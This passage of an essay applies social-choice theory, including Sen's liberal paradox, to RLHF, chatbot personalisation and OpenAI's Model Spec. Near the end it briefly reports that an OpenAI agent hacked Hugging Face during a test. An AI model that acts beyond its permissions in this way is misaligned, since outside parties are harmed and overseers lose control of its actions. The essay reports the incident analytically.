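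His main result is that in many societies the two kinds of change are the same. It requires people to care only about interests, their own and other people's, and to be *nonpaternalistic*, which here means accepting any change that everyone else accepts and that doesn't damage their own interests. Suppose Anna and Ben each give the other's interests half the weight of their own:

$$p_A = v_A + \tfrac{1}{2} v_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_B = v_B + \tfrac{1}{2} v_A$$

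where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how much they like a state. Substituting for $v_B$ gives

$$p_A = \tfrac{3}{4} v_A + \tfrac{1}{2} p_B$$

If Ben wants a change and it doesn't damage Anna's interests, the right-hand side goes up, so Anna wants it too. Green proves that something similar holds for any number of people, given some technical assumptions and a more substantial one, that people agree about how much a change matters to each person. If Anna thinks that moving from a hovel to a cottage would do more for Clara than moving from a mansion to a palace, everyone else who cares about Clara must think so too.

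Green concludes that economists who look only at unanimous preferences often respect people's interests without mentioning them. He makes an exception for fields such as education and medicine, since parents, for example, may agree that arithmetic and art are both good for children but disagree about how much each matters. Prude is another exception, because he objects to a change that Lewd wants and that doesn't damage Prude's own interests. Mill's principle therefore goes further than unanimity mainly where people meddle or disagree about what is good for one another, which is also where a personal sphere is most useful.

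### Non-interference

The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani have studied *non-interference*, a principle inspired by Mill that doesn't require a list of private matters. It applies to a society that ranks states by people's utilities. Suppose society ranks $x$ above $y$. Something then makes Anna worse off in both states, or better off in both, and affects nobody else. Under non-interference, if Anna still prefers $x$, society must not now rank $y$ above $x$.

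A society that adds up utilities can violate this. Suppose Anna falls ill:

| | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ before her illness | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| $y$ before her illness | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| $x$ after her illness | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| $y$ after her illness | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Anna prefers $x$ throughout, and Ben is as well off in each state as before. But society switches from $x$ to $y$, so Anna loses the state she prefers as well as her health.

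Non-interference gives Anna much less power than Sen's condition does. She isn't decisive over anything, and society may rank $y$ above $x$ from the start, however much she prefers $x$. Even so, Mariotti and Veneziani proved that if non-interference covers every change of this kind, only a dictatorship can satisfy both it and the Pareto principle.

The two-person case shows why. Suppose Anna prefers $x$, Ben prefers $y$, and society sides with Anna. Raising or lowering Anna's utilities can't make society side with Ben, as long as she still prefers $x$. Changing Ben's utilities can't do it either. If society switched to $y$, we could undo the change, and non-interference would forbid society to switch back against Ben. But society sided with Anna at the original utilities, so it can't have switched. So once society has sided with Anna in one disagreement, it can never side with Ben in another,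 however much he stands to gain. The Pareto principle rules out treating their disagreements as ties, so Anna is a dictator.

The principle is easier to satisfy if it covers only losses. A society that ranks states by the position of the worst-off person then never violates it. Mariotti and Veneziani showed that if we add the strong Pareto principle and equal treatment of persons, we have to give priority to the worst off. That result is interesting for equality, but it does little to protect Lewd's freedom to read. Non-interference depends only on how well off people are, so it doesn't distinguish a society that lets him read from one that takes his book away and makes it up to him in some other way.

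### Choosing the rules before playing

If neither Mill's principle nor a list of features settles who has which rights, perhaps society should decide. Sen asked the theorists who represent rights as game forms how to settle who should have which rights. Suzumura and Yoshihara observe that he never addressed this question for his own account.

One proposal is that society decide in two stages. It first chooses a game form, before anyone knows what preferences people will have about outcomes, and people then play by its rules. In the first stage, each person ranks pairs $(x, \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a system of rights and $x$ is an outcome that it produces. These rankings can reflect how an outcome comes about. Arrow had remarked, for example, that someone might prefer a distribution of goods that results from a free market to the same distribution under government rationing.

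In Suzumura and Yoshihara's train example, if both passengers judge the rules only by their outcomes, the smoker wants free smoking and the non-smoker wants smoking by permission. They then disagree about the rule just as they would about the smoking itself. But a smoker who thinks nobody should have to breathe his smoke could support smoking by permission, even though he would enjoy free smoking more.

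Combining people's rankings of rules is itself a problem of social choice, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to it. Suzumura and Yoshihara show that the theorem applies even if everyone is self-interested in a fairly simple way. Under any given rules, people want the outcome they like best, and if two sets of rules lead to the same outcome, they prefer the one that gives them more power. If society respects unanimity and compares any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person's ranking determines which rules society chooses.

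Society can escape this if everyone except the would-be dictator rejects any rules that leave them powerless, whatever the outcome. There is then a non-dictatorial procedure that always chooses rules that are efficient and liberal and always have an equilibrium.

Rules count as liberal here if each person can rule out at least one state, which need not have anything to do with private matters. A rule that let any citizen make the whole town wear grey would therefore count as liberal. Rules count as efficient if, whenever they have equilibria, at least one is Pareto-efficient. The ordinary rule that Prude and Lewd each decide about their own copy fails this standard, because both would prefer another outcome to its only equilibrium, so the procedure can never choose it. Peleg's result about vetoes implies that even the rules the procedure does choose have an inefficient equilibrium for some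 preferences.

### Unanimous support for illiberal rules

Gotoh and colleagues use a more demanding test that requires each person to control every indisputably private matter. No rule of Sen's kind passes, because rights this broad lead to Gibbard's cycle, so society has to choose a game form instead. In the one they construct, people choose in turn and can respond to earlier choices, which guarantees an equilibrium. However, if people are choosing shirts, the last person to choose can also decide whether the shirts match.

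Under their procedure, society ranks liberal rules above illiberal ones as long as at least one person does, even if everyone else is selfish or intolerant. The procedure treats everyone alike and respects unanimity, but it drops Arrow's condition of independence. Keeping that condition also requires somebody who compares systems of rights by how much liberty they give, regardless of the outcomes.

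Sen's paradox can therefore recur at the first stage. Suppose Prude and Lewd can either decide about their own reading or let a committee hand out the books, and they know that the committee will give this book to Prude. If they care only about who reads it, both prefer the committee, and a society that respects unanimity has to set one up. Riley hoped that people who thought about all their future reading would choose a more liberal code. One person who prefers liberal rules for their own sake is enough to stop the paradox from recurring, just as one liberal was enough to avoid it under Sen's rule for withdrawing meddlesome preferences. Gotoh and colleagues also conclude that liberty ultimately depends on people's attitudes and not on the procedure.

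Their procedure also can't determine which matters are private beyond dispute. They put shirts on that list from the start, but leave smoking for people to settle when they choose the rules. In a town where people quarrel about what women may wear, shirts wouldn't belong on the list, and the town would have to settle that quarrel before it could use the procedure.

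## What the theorem implies for AI systems trained on many people's preferences

A chatbot's developer has to decide which of many possible answers it should give. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. They then train the language model that generates the chatbot's answers to produce ones with high scores. People often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer a single score, so the developer has made a social choice by combining many people's rankings into one.

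Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this resembles. The standard reward model $r$ assumes that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

If comparisons are unlimited and each answer can have any score, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the *Borda count*. This voting rule ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. With three answers, this is equivalent to giving an answer two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second.

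### Mishra's theorem

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. The people who compare answers, called *reinforcers*, rank the model's possible outputs. A reinforcer may have a *protected domain*, a set of pairs of outputs over which that person's preference should prevail. With outputs in place of social states, the choice version of Sen's theorem implies that no rule that works for every profile can both satisfy the Pareto principle and respect the protected pairs of two or more reinforcers.

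Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot achieve universal alignment, and that any model built this way "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". At best, developers can build separate models, each narrowly aligned with a particular task or group.

The theorem implies only that every rule fails for some profile, not for every profile or every user. With a single copy of the novel, for example, only two of the 36 possible profiles caused a clash. Serving a narrower group doesn't remove the problem by itself, since two people are enough for the proof, but it helps if the group's members have similar preferences. If they all rank the outputs the same way, their shared favourite respects every right and every unanimous preference. Narrow alignment is then another way of restricting the domain.

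### An example with no conflict

Mishra illustrates the theorem with three outputs about a political party X: (1) X is fascist, (2) X is not fascist, and (3) X's agenda is too complicated for either label. Two reinforcers rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | output 3 | output 1 | output 2 |
| B | output 2 | output 3 | output 1 |

A is supposed to decide between outputs 1 and 3, and B between outputs 2 and 3. (Mishra's text gives both rights to B, apparently by mistake, but the result is the same.) A's right rules out output 1, and B's right rules out output 3. This doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle, although Mishra says it does. A and B agree only in preferring output 3 to output 1. Nothing rules out output 2, and the social ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the shared preference.

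To get Sen's case, we have to change B's ranking to 1, 2, 3. B now dislikes evasive answers and would rather hear either verdict than none.

- A prefers output 3 to output 1 and has the right to decide, so output 1 is out.
- B prefers output 2 to output 3 and has the right to decide, so output 3 is out.
- Both prefer output 1 to output 2, so output 2 is out.

A and B now have the same preferences as Prude and Lewd, where output 1 stands for "Prude reads", output 2 for "Lewd reads" and output 3 for "nobody reads". So the error affects the illustration but not the theorem.

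With the printed rankings, RLHF would select output 3, which has 3 Borda points against 2 for output 2 and 1 for output 1. This violates B's right, even though output 2 was available and would have satisfied every condition. With the corrected rankings, RLHF would select output 1, which has 3 points, and this violates A's right.

### Treating everyone's comparisons alike

The Borda count violates B's right because its result doesn't depend on who has which right. It is *anonymous*, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap their ballots (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024). Standard reward learning is anonymous too, because it uses only the share of people who prefer one answer to another.

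An anonymous rule, which ignores who holds which preferences, can't give even one person the kind of right Sen had in mind. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A has the right to choose between them, and A and B disagree. If A and B swapped rankings, A's right would require the opposite output, but an anonymous rule would select the same one. This argument needs neither the Pareto principle nor a second person with a right. Mishra wants a democratic method that treats all reinforcers the same. If that means anonymity, the requirement already excludes protected domains.

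Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might depart from anonymity, for instance by giving more weight to experienced evaluators. But to protect a personal sphere, a developer would need to know whom each output is for as well as whose judgment is better.

### One output for everyone

Suppose first that the model gives the same answer to everyone who asks about party X. Then no two outputs differ only in A's private affairs, and it is hard to see why A should have a right to choose between outputs 1 and 3. Mishra describes A as reluctant to reveal a political bias, but A reveals nothing when the model calls a party fascist.

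*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) makes a similar point about state surveillance. Sen's condition is sensible when the alternatives specify personal matters, such as the colour of someone's wallpaper. Applying it to surveillance would give at least two people dictatorial power over part of what the state does to everybody.

Sen's theorem still holds for shared outputs, but it is no reason for concern there, because a liberal has no reason to want minimal liberalism for them. People may have other complaints about shared outputs. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that majority preferences can conflict with minority protection even where aggregation is technically possible. A religious minority might object if the chatbot always described the minority's beliefs in the majority's terms. That is a serious complaint about fairness or respect, but it doesn't imply that the description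 is a private matter for each member.

One response is to build separate AI systems for groups that disagree. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to people who can't agree on a restaurant and split up so that each group can go to its favourite. They add that separate systems might divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict with one another, and that some systems, such as one adopted by a national government, can't easily be split.

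### An output for each user

A chatbot can also give different users different answers, even if they all use the same underlying model. A social state is then a list

$$(o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n)$$

in which $o_i$ is the output that user $i$ receives. Personal pairs now exist, because two lists can differ only in Anna's output, just as two states could differ only in the colour of her walls.

If we count only what each user wants for themselves, preferences are privately oriented in Hammond's sense, so rights and the Pareto principle never conflict. The developer can give every user the output they like best, as long as giving one user their favourite doesn't stop another from getting theirs.

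Conflicts can return once we count preferences about other people's outputs. Suppose Prude and Lewd each ask for a summary of the novel, and the chatbot can include the sex scenes or leave them out. Prude wants them left out of his summary, but cares more about keeping them out of Lewd's. Lewd wants them in his, but cares more about getting them into Prude's. If each gets the summary he wants for himself, both would prefer to swap, as in the case of the two copies. Gibbard's cycle can also return, for example if two students ask for essay topics and one wants the same topic as the other, who wants a different one.

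So the theorem matters in this setting only if the developer counts what people want for one another. RLHF may do so without anyone deciding that it should, because raters often compare answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. A rater who picks the summary without the sex scenes may be choosing what he would like to read, what he thinks the user would like, or what he thinks the user ought to see. The first two are at least attempts to find a good answer for the reader. The third is a meddlesome preference, but it produces the same data as the others.

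### Ten users and ninety objectors

Personal spheres can conflict with aggregation even when preferences aren't unanimous. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ten ask questions about sex, and each gains 8 units of utility from a frank answer compared with a refusal. The other 90 never ask such questions or see the answers, but each loses 1 unit from knowing the chatbot gives them.

| What the developer counts | Gain to the 10 | Loss to the 90 | Total | Result |
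|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 80 | 90 | −10 | refuse |
| only each user's own output | 80 | 0 | 80 | answer frankly |

If all preferences count, the ten get their answers only as long as there are fewer than 80 objectors. The number of objectors has nothing to do with the ten's own questions or how much they benefit from the answers. Summing all preferences therefore violates minimal liberalism here, although this isn't Sen's paradox, since the ten and the ninety disagree. Leaving out preferences about other people's outputs restores minimal liberalism, as Dworkin's filter did in the case of the novel. If the ninety didn't care, the sum would favour frank answers without any filter. This fits Nakamura's weaker liberalism condition, which protects a person's choice only when it leaves everyone else's utility unchanged.

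People who want AI systems to maximise a sum of individual utilities often appeal to a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the theorem assumes that everyone's preferences, and the system's, meet the requirements of expected-utility theory. If the system must also follow unanimous preferences, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The developer still has to decide what each person's utility function covers. If it covers the whole list of outputs, the disapproval of the ninety counts. If it covers only that person's own output, the result may go against something that everybody wants for everybody else.

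RLHF doesn't reliably maximise either sum. Suppose each of the ninety loses only 0.5 units. The full sum is then higher for frank answers, by 80 − 45 = 35 units. Now suppose everyone compares the two policies, with the randomness in each person's choices that the standard reward model assumes. The ten almost always choose frank answers, and each of the ninety chooses refusal about 62 per cent of the time. Refusal wins about 56 per cent of all comparisons, so it gets the higher score.

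Halpern and colleagues explain that the share of people who prefer one answer to another doesn't give enough information about how strongly they feel, so no method that uses only these shares can always find the answer with the highest total utility. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one provides enough information. That would help a developer calculate total utility, but not decide whether to count the disapproval of the ninety.

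### What recent work adds

Most recent work on alignment as social choice is about aggregating preferences better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review that describes RLHF as having a "hidden ballot", divides the subject into five themes. These include people's differing preferences, strategic behaviour and governance, but not individual rights. Halpern and colleagues discuss several conditions for a good rule, none of which gives a person authority over a particular output.

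RLHF may violate one of those conditions, the Pareto principle itself. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks it higher. But in practice, a reward model calculates all its scores from one limited set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the best overall fit can then rank two answers in the opposite order to everyone's preferences. This can happen because the comparisons that affect the fit most can push the parameters in a direction that reverses the unanimous ranking.

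*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that some more flexible reward models have the same problem, and that a suitable choice of comparisons can prevent it in an idealised case. So a developer can't assume that RLHF satisfies Sen's Pareto condition. But these violations are by-products of fitting the model, and there is no reason to expect them where somebody's right is at stake. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity is more likely with only a few principles, but principles have no private matters for a right to protect.

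Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, come closer to protecting individuals. They show how to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose, and measure welfare against a model that picks between two options at random. In the example with a loss of 1 unit for each of the ninety, let $p$ be the probability of a frank answer. Each of the ten then has welfare of $8(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and each of the ninety $-(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Total welfare is

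$$80\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 90\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -10\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is highest if the chatbot always refuses. Each of the ten is then 4 units below the baseline. If nobody may fall more than 2 units below it, $p$ has to be at least a quarter, so the ten get a frank answer one time in four. If nobody may fall below it at all, $p$ has to be exactly a half.

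The limit protects the ten because they have a lot to lose, not because they have a right to the answers. It counts the ten losing an answer and the ninety disapproving of it as the same kind of harm. If the ninety were more easily upset, the same limit would protect them from the ten.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) comes closest to describing a personal sphere, although it starts from Arrow's theorem rather than Sen's. Suppose 60 per cent of people want direct answers and 40 per cent want careful qualifications. A model trained on the pooled comparisons will be direct with everyone, while a personalised one can give each user what they want. Gârbacea would personalise behaviour whose effects are mainly internal to the user, such as tone, length and level of detail, and would keep behaviour with external effects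 the same for everyone, including factual accuracy and content that harms third parties. Sensitive or value-laden topics fall between the two, and Gârbacea would personalise them only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

This resembles Mill's distinction between what chiefly concerns the individual and what concerns others, and it raises the same question about people who are upset by what others do in private. Gârbacea says that personalisation is a Pareto improvement because it serves minorities better without making anyone else worse off. That is true if users care only about their own answers. But if the chatbot starts giving the ten users frank answers, each of the ninety is 1 unit worse off by their own reckoning. The change is a Pareto improvement only if we don't count their disapproval.

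## Whether AI systems should protect personal spheres

A developer who can give each user a different answer still has to decide who should control that answer. Gârbacea would mostly leave it to the user. Some other researchers would combine everyone's preferences, while others would instead have people agree on norms for each kind of AI system.

### Personalise, aggregate or negotiate

Gârbacea argues that personalisation respects people's authority over their own values and also works better. On LaMP, a test of how well models adapt to individual users, personalised models beat the others by 15 to 30 per cent. One method splits the reward for an answer $y$ into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that belongs to user $i$:

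$$r_i(y) = s(y) + t_i(y)$$

Gârbacea wants factual accuracy to stay the same whatever users prefer, but this formula doesn't guarantee it. If a false but flattering answer loses 5 points in $s$ and gains 6 in $t_i$, the user gets that answer. Accuracy would have to limit which answers the model may give, as a side constraint does, instead of being a term in the sum, as a goal right is.

The usual argument for aggregating everyone's preferences is Harsanyi's theorem, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Andrew Critch, Stuart Russell and Abram Demski for it. Harsanyi also argued that everyone's utility should have equal weight, by imagining someone who is equally likely to be any member of society. In the example of ten users who want frank answers and ninety who object, this person would choose refusal, because the expected loss from frank answers is slightly larger than the expected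 gain.

Someone who favours aggregation can still protect the ten users who ask the questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that Harsanyi's theorem fits most naturally with preferences about one's own welfare. If the developer adds up only those, the ten get their answers as long as the other ninety disapprove without suffering. The paper's main objections are to a single system that satisfies the preferences of all humanity. The calculation would be intractable, no developer has an incentive to build an impartial planner, and whoever controlled it would have immense power. These are good objections to a planner for the whole world, but they have less force against a company deciding how its chatbot should answer questions.

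*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing aggregation with norms that people negotiate for each role an AI system plays. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should serve its user without harming others, a standard the paper compares to Mill's harm principle. Even if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, the paper suggests that copyright holders might still have a veto, because respecting them requires taking their claims seriously. Such a veto would resemble decisiveness in Sen's sense, since it would hold whatever the majority wants.

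If people fail to agree on norms, the paper suggests following the norms they would have agreed on, or letting people run separate systems if these have little effect on anyone else. For private uses, negotiation therefore leads to much the same result as personalisation. But a developer can only guess what people would have agreed on. What they do agree on may also be illiberal, as when Prude and Lewd both prefer a committee that hands out the books. The paper also considers a stricter standard, under which nobody could reasonably reject the norms. We would then have to decide whether Prude's disapproval is a reasonable ground for rejecting a norm that lets Lewd read.

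### The answers to Sen as designs

Suppose again that a chatbot summarises the novel for both men. Each cares more about whether the other's summary includes the sex scenes than about whether his own does. The main answers to the paradox suggest different ways to build the chatbot.

| Design | Who gets the scenes |
|---|---|
| The chatbot never changes one user's summary to please another | Lewd |
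| Each user has a setting for his own summaries | Lewd |
| Each user has a setting and may sign it away | Prude, if they make a deal |
| Training ignores preferences about other people's summaries | Lewd |
| Training counts every preference | Prude |

A fixed limit on what the system may do to anyone follows Nozick's view of rights. The limit is simple to state and no majority can override it, but it applies even when breaking it once would prevent several similar wrongs. If an assistant may never disclose a user's private messages, it may not do so even to warn five people whose messages that user is about to leak.

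User-held settings follow the game-form approach. They let people choose for themselves, but Prude and Lewd end up with summaries they would both like to swap. Someone also has to decide who controls each setting. That's easy for a phone, but if Anna and Ben share a kitchen speaker, a setting for how loudly it talks at night raises the same problem as the piano.

If users can sign their settings away, Prude and Lewd can swap. Sen objected that they couldn't check each other's compliance, but here the chatbot could help, because it writes both summaries and could release them only together. It still couldn't make Prude read the scenes or stop Lewd from asking another chatbot for them. Users might also have to sign their settings away to get something they need. For example, an employer might hire only people who let the company lock the settings on their assistants at home. As with the mine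 owner, an inalienable setting would then protect some workers and keep others from getting the job.

Waivers are more attractive when people use them to bind themselves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise, to align their immediate actions with their longer-term goals, from goals that somebody else sets for them. Anna might tell her assistant not to help her shop after midnight. If she changes her mind at one in the morning, the assistant must either help her, which makes the waiver useless, or override what she wants now. She could require a day's notice for any change to this rule, which at least makes the delay her own choice.

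The remaining option is to filter the training data, as Dworkin would filter preferences. A developer might keep only users' comparisons of answers to their own prompts. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge them on criteria such as whether they follow the instructions or are harmful, rather than reporting what they want as users. A strict filter would throw out most of these judgments, including warnings that an answer could hurt someone. So instead of deleting data, the developer would have to ask raters separately what they want for themselves and what could harm others. Sen's version of the filter would also require asking them which of their preferences they want counted.

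### What developers fix and what users can change

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which combines fixed limits with user settings. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, depending on whether they come from OpenAI, developers (businesses that build products on its models) or users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains what this means for users.

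| Kind of rule | Examples | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | no help with catastrophic or direct physical harm, no lawbreaking | no |
| User-level defaults | truthfulness, objectivity | yes, by an explicit instruction |
| Guidelines | tone, style | yes, and the model may also infer the change from context |

A chatbot should insult a user who asks for insults for fun, but it should refuse to tell a user how to make a bomb. It should also write a business plan for a tobacco company on request, without first demanding an ethical justification. Many people would like the chatbot to lecture the user who requests this plan, but the Spec doesn't take their preference into account. The tobacco example is more about intellectual freedom than privacy, however, because a tobacco company also affects its customers.

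The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance because answers should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. Objectivity is still the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based only on a guess about what they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

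Some of the fixed rules protect users from themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages the model from contributing to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on it. Root-level rules hold in every conversation, so an adult who wants the chatbot to be his only companion can't switch this section off. Mill wouldn't have accepted the man's own good as a reason to overrule him. OpenAI can reply that it is only declining to provide a certain kind of company, not forcing anyone. That reply is fair if he can find such company elsewhere. OpenAI also has extra rules for users under 18, which fit Mill's principle better because he applied it only to adults.

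All this describes what OpenAI intends. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, trains its models with a written constitution. The model criticises its own answers against the constitution's principles, and the results become training data. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, which drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on work by AI laboratories. One principle was to choose the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that this reduces many different perspectives to a single prompt. From the standpoint of personal spheres, it also lets likely offence to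 people outside the conversation affect what a user can read.

### What people ask for

Developers have started to consult the public. In September 2025, OpenAI made several changes to the Model Spec based on public input, through a process it calls Collective Alignment. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found one attempt to write a constitution for a model with public participation, and it included only US citizens. They also describe the Global AI Dialogues, which asked people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan about AI in education, public services and culture. The participants agreed that AI should be accessible but disagreed about what this meant. In education, Nigerians took it to mean good output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalisation.

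Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's own evidence comes from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, with samples chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants imagined instructing an AI model how to behave, and described in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see. One researcher sorted all the answers by the values they mentioned, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. The two agreed only moderately, so small differences between the figures don't mean much.

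Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49 per cent of respondents. No other value reached a quarter. Even those who wanted the truth disagreed about where to find it, since some asked for expert consensus and others for unpopular views. On some matters they wanted opposite things:

| | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI seems human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| The AI has guardrails, such as refusals and warnings | 106 | 18 | 38 |
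| The AI adapts to the user or the situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |

Disagreement about whether a chatbot should seem human is a good reason to offer a setting. One respondent wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea creepy. With a setting, each could have the chatbot they prefer. Many respondents similarly asked for a behaviour only by default or only on request.

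Guardrails are harder to leave to a user setting, which would satisfy people who want them for themselves but not people who want them for everyone else. One respondent complained that a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, a very private use. Another wrote that the AI shouldn't help terrorists.

The PRISM question doesn't separate these two wishes. It refers to "an AI language model" without specifying whether this is the respondent's own assistant or one that everybody uses. When someone asks for answers that fit their religious views, we can't tell whether they would want the same answers for an atheist. The survey therefore shows that people want different things, but not how many have meddlesome preferences. Ordinary RLHF data have the same defect.

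A survey could measure how many people want to restrict other people's chatbots by asking each person how their own assistant should behave, and then which of those features they would require in a stranger's. The Cologne experiment on paternalism makes it likely that some people want such restrictions, but choices about money may be a poor guide to how many do.

PRISM also gives some reason to doubt that people's choices between answers reveal what they want, even for themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the dataset and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These numbers are very small, but they support OpenAI's policy of treating truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can change. A system that learned from those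 two choices would give the users less accurate answers, although most people say they want accuracy.

### When an assistant acts in the world

A summary of a novel mostly affects its reader, but many AI systems now act on their users' behalf. Suppose Anna tells her assistant to make sure she gets a table on Friday. It books ten restaurants and cancels nine of them an hour before dinner. Anna got what she asked for, and her settings allowed it, but nine restaurants have empty tables that other people were unable to book. Few of the actions an assistant can take affect only Anna's private affairs, so a right over her own sphere justifies much less here than it does with summaries.

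Gârbacea would apply uniform rules here, but they can't cover every external effect. If Anna's assistant books the last table in town, somebody else misses out, as the losers do in Mill's example of a competition for a job. We need to know which effects count as wrongs, and negotiated norms seem more useful for deciding that than preferences. Restaurants and diners could agree on a rule against multiple bookings even if they agreed on little else.

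OpenAI's principles for such assistants, from September 2025, compare them to a consultant working for a client. The assistants should act only within limits the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. Infobae reports that the October 2026 version makes controlling side effects a user-level principle, so an explicit instruction from the user could override it. This makes sense if Anna loses some of her own files, but less sense if nine restaurants lose out, because she can't accept a loss on their behalf. The hard rules against physical harm and lawbreaking still apply, but careless bookings may not break any law.

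An assistant may also fail to keep to its limits. CNA connects the new Spec with growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Even a careful division between what users may and may not decide doesn't protect outsiders from a system that ignores it.

### Isolation and changing values

Personalisation may also harm the people it is supposed to serve. Someone whose chatbot always agrees with them may hear fewer opposing views, and if everybody has such a chatbot, people may find it harder to discuss anything together. Gârbacea also worries that people will become locked into their current values because nothing prompts them to reconsider. In the worst case, the system gradually changes what people want to suit its developer, and is then presented as giving them what they want.

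Personalised chatbots can divide opinion, and giving everyone the same chatbot has similar dangers. Gârbacea cites a study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70 per cent after people had used language models extensively. If this result holds up, shared models can make opinions more uniform.

Gârbacea replies that people also have preferences about their preferences. Many don't want to live in a bubble, and a system could learn this and show them opposing views. This helps only people who want to be challenged. For those who are happy as they are, Gârbacea would still require some diversity of viewpoints, which limits their control for their own good or for the sake of public debate. A liberal could accept a milder version that shows opposing views by default but lets users turn them off.

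An assistant also has to decide which changes in a person's values to go along with. People's tastes change when they learn something or take up a new way of life, but also when they adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers several ways to decide which of these changes to respect and finds problems with all of them. It recommends that when a choice is hard, the assistant should help the person make an informed decision and not pretend to know which option is better.

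### The price in privacy

A system needs information about its users to adapt to them. Gârbacea notes that it may also infer things they never told it, such as their health or sexual orientation, from harmless-looking preferences about style and content. A system meant to protect Lewd's private life could end up with a detailed record of it. Some people would accept this, and one PRISM respondent wanted the AI to know what they did online so that it could make better suggestions. About 1 per cent of respondents said they didn't want personalisation at all.

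How much privacy a user loses depends heavily on the method. If Lewd uses a switch to include the sex scenes, the system has to store only one fact about him, which he knows. If it infers his taste from years of conversations, it stores far more, and he may not know what it has inferred. Gârbacea would let users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. The new Model Spec includes similar guidance. In Infobae's example, a model comparing job offers may use the person's earlier remark that they like predictable hours, but it should show this assumption so that they can correct it. Explicit settings are less convenient than automatic inference, but they fit the idea of a personal sphere better because the user has made the choice.

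### Who draws the sphere

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and decides which rules nobody else can change. It keeps the list of hard rules short because it doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone, as it would if it trained models to obey only the instructions they considered good for society. This is a reason to give users a large personal sphere, but somebody still has to set its limits, even if users can choose nearly everything.

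A republican would add that users keep their freedom only as long as OpenAI lets them. OpenAI revised the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August and October 2026, and it can shrink their personal sphere whenever it likes. On Pettit's account, its users therefore resemble the servant with an easygoing master.

OpenAI limits itself to some extent. It has promised never to give ChatGPT hidden instructions that intentionally compromise its objectivity, and it says it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue. It also publishes the Spec so that people can criticise it. Publication makes a bad change easier to notice, but OpenAI decides how to respond to the criticism, and it could revise the promises too.

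Users can also switch to another company, which gives developers a reason to treat them well. But someone whose assistant has learned their preferences over years will lose a lot by leaving, unless they can take those preferences with them. Personalisation therefore weakens this protection, while also giving people more to protect.

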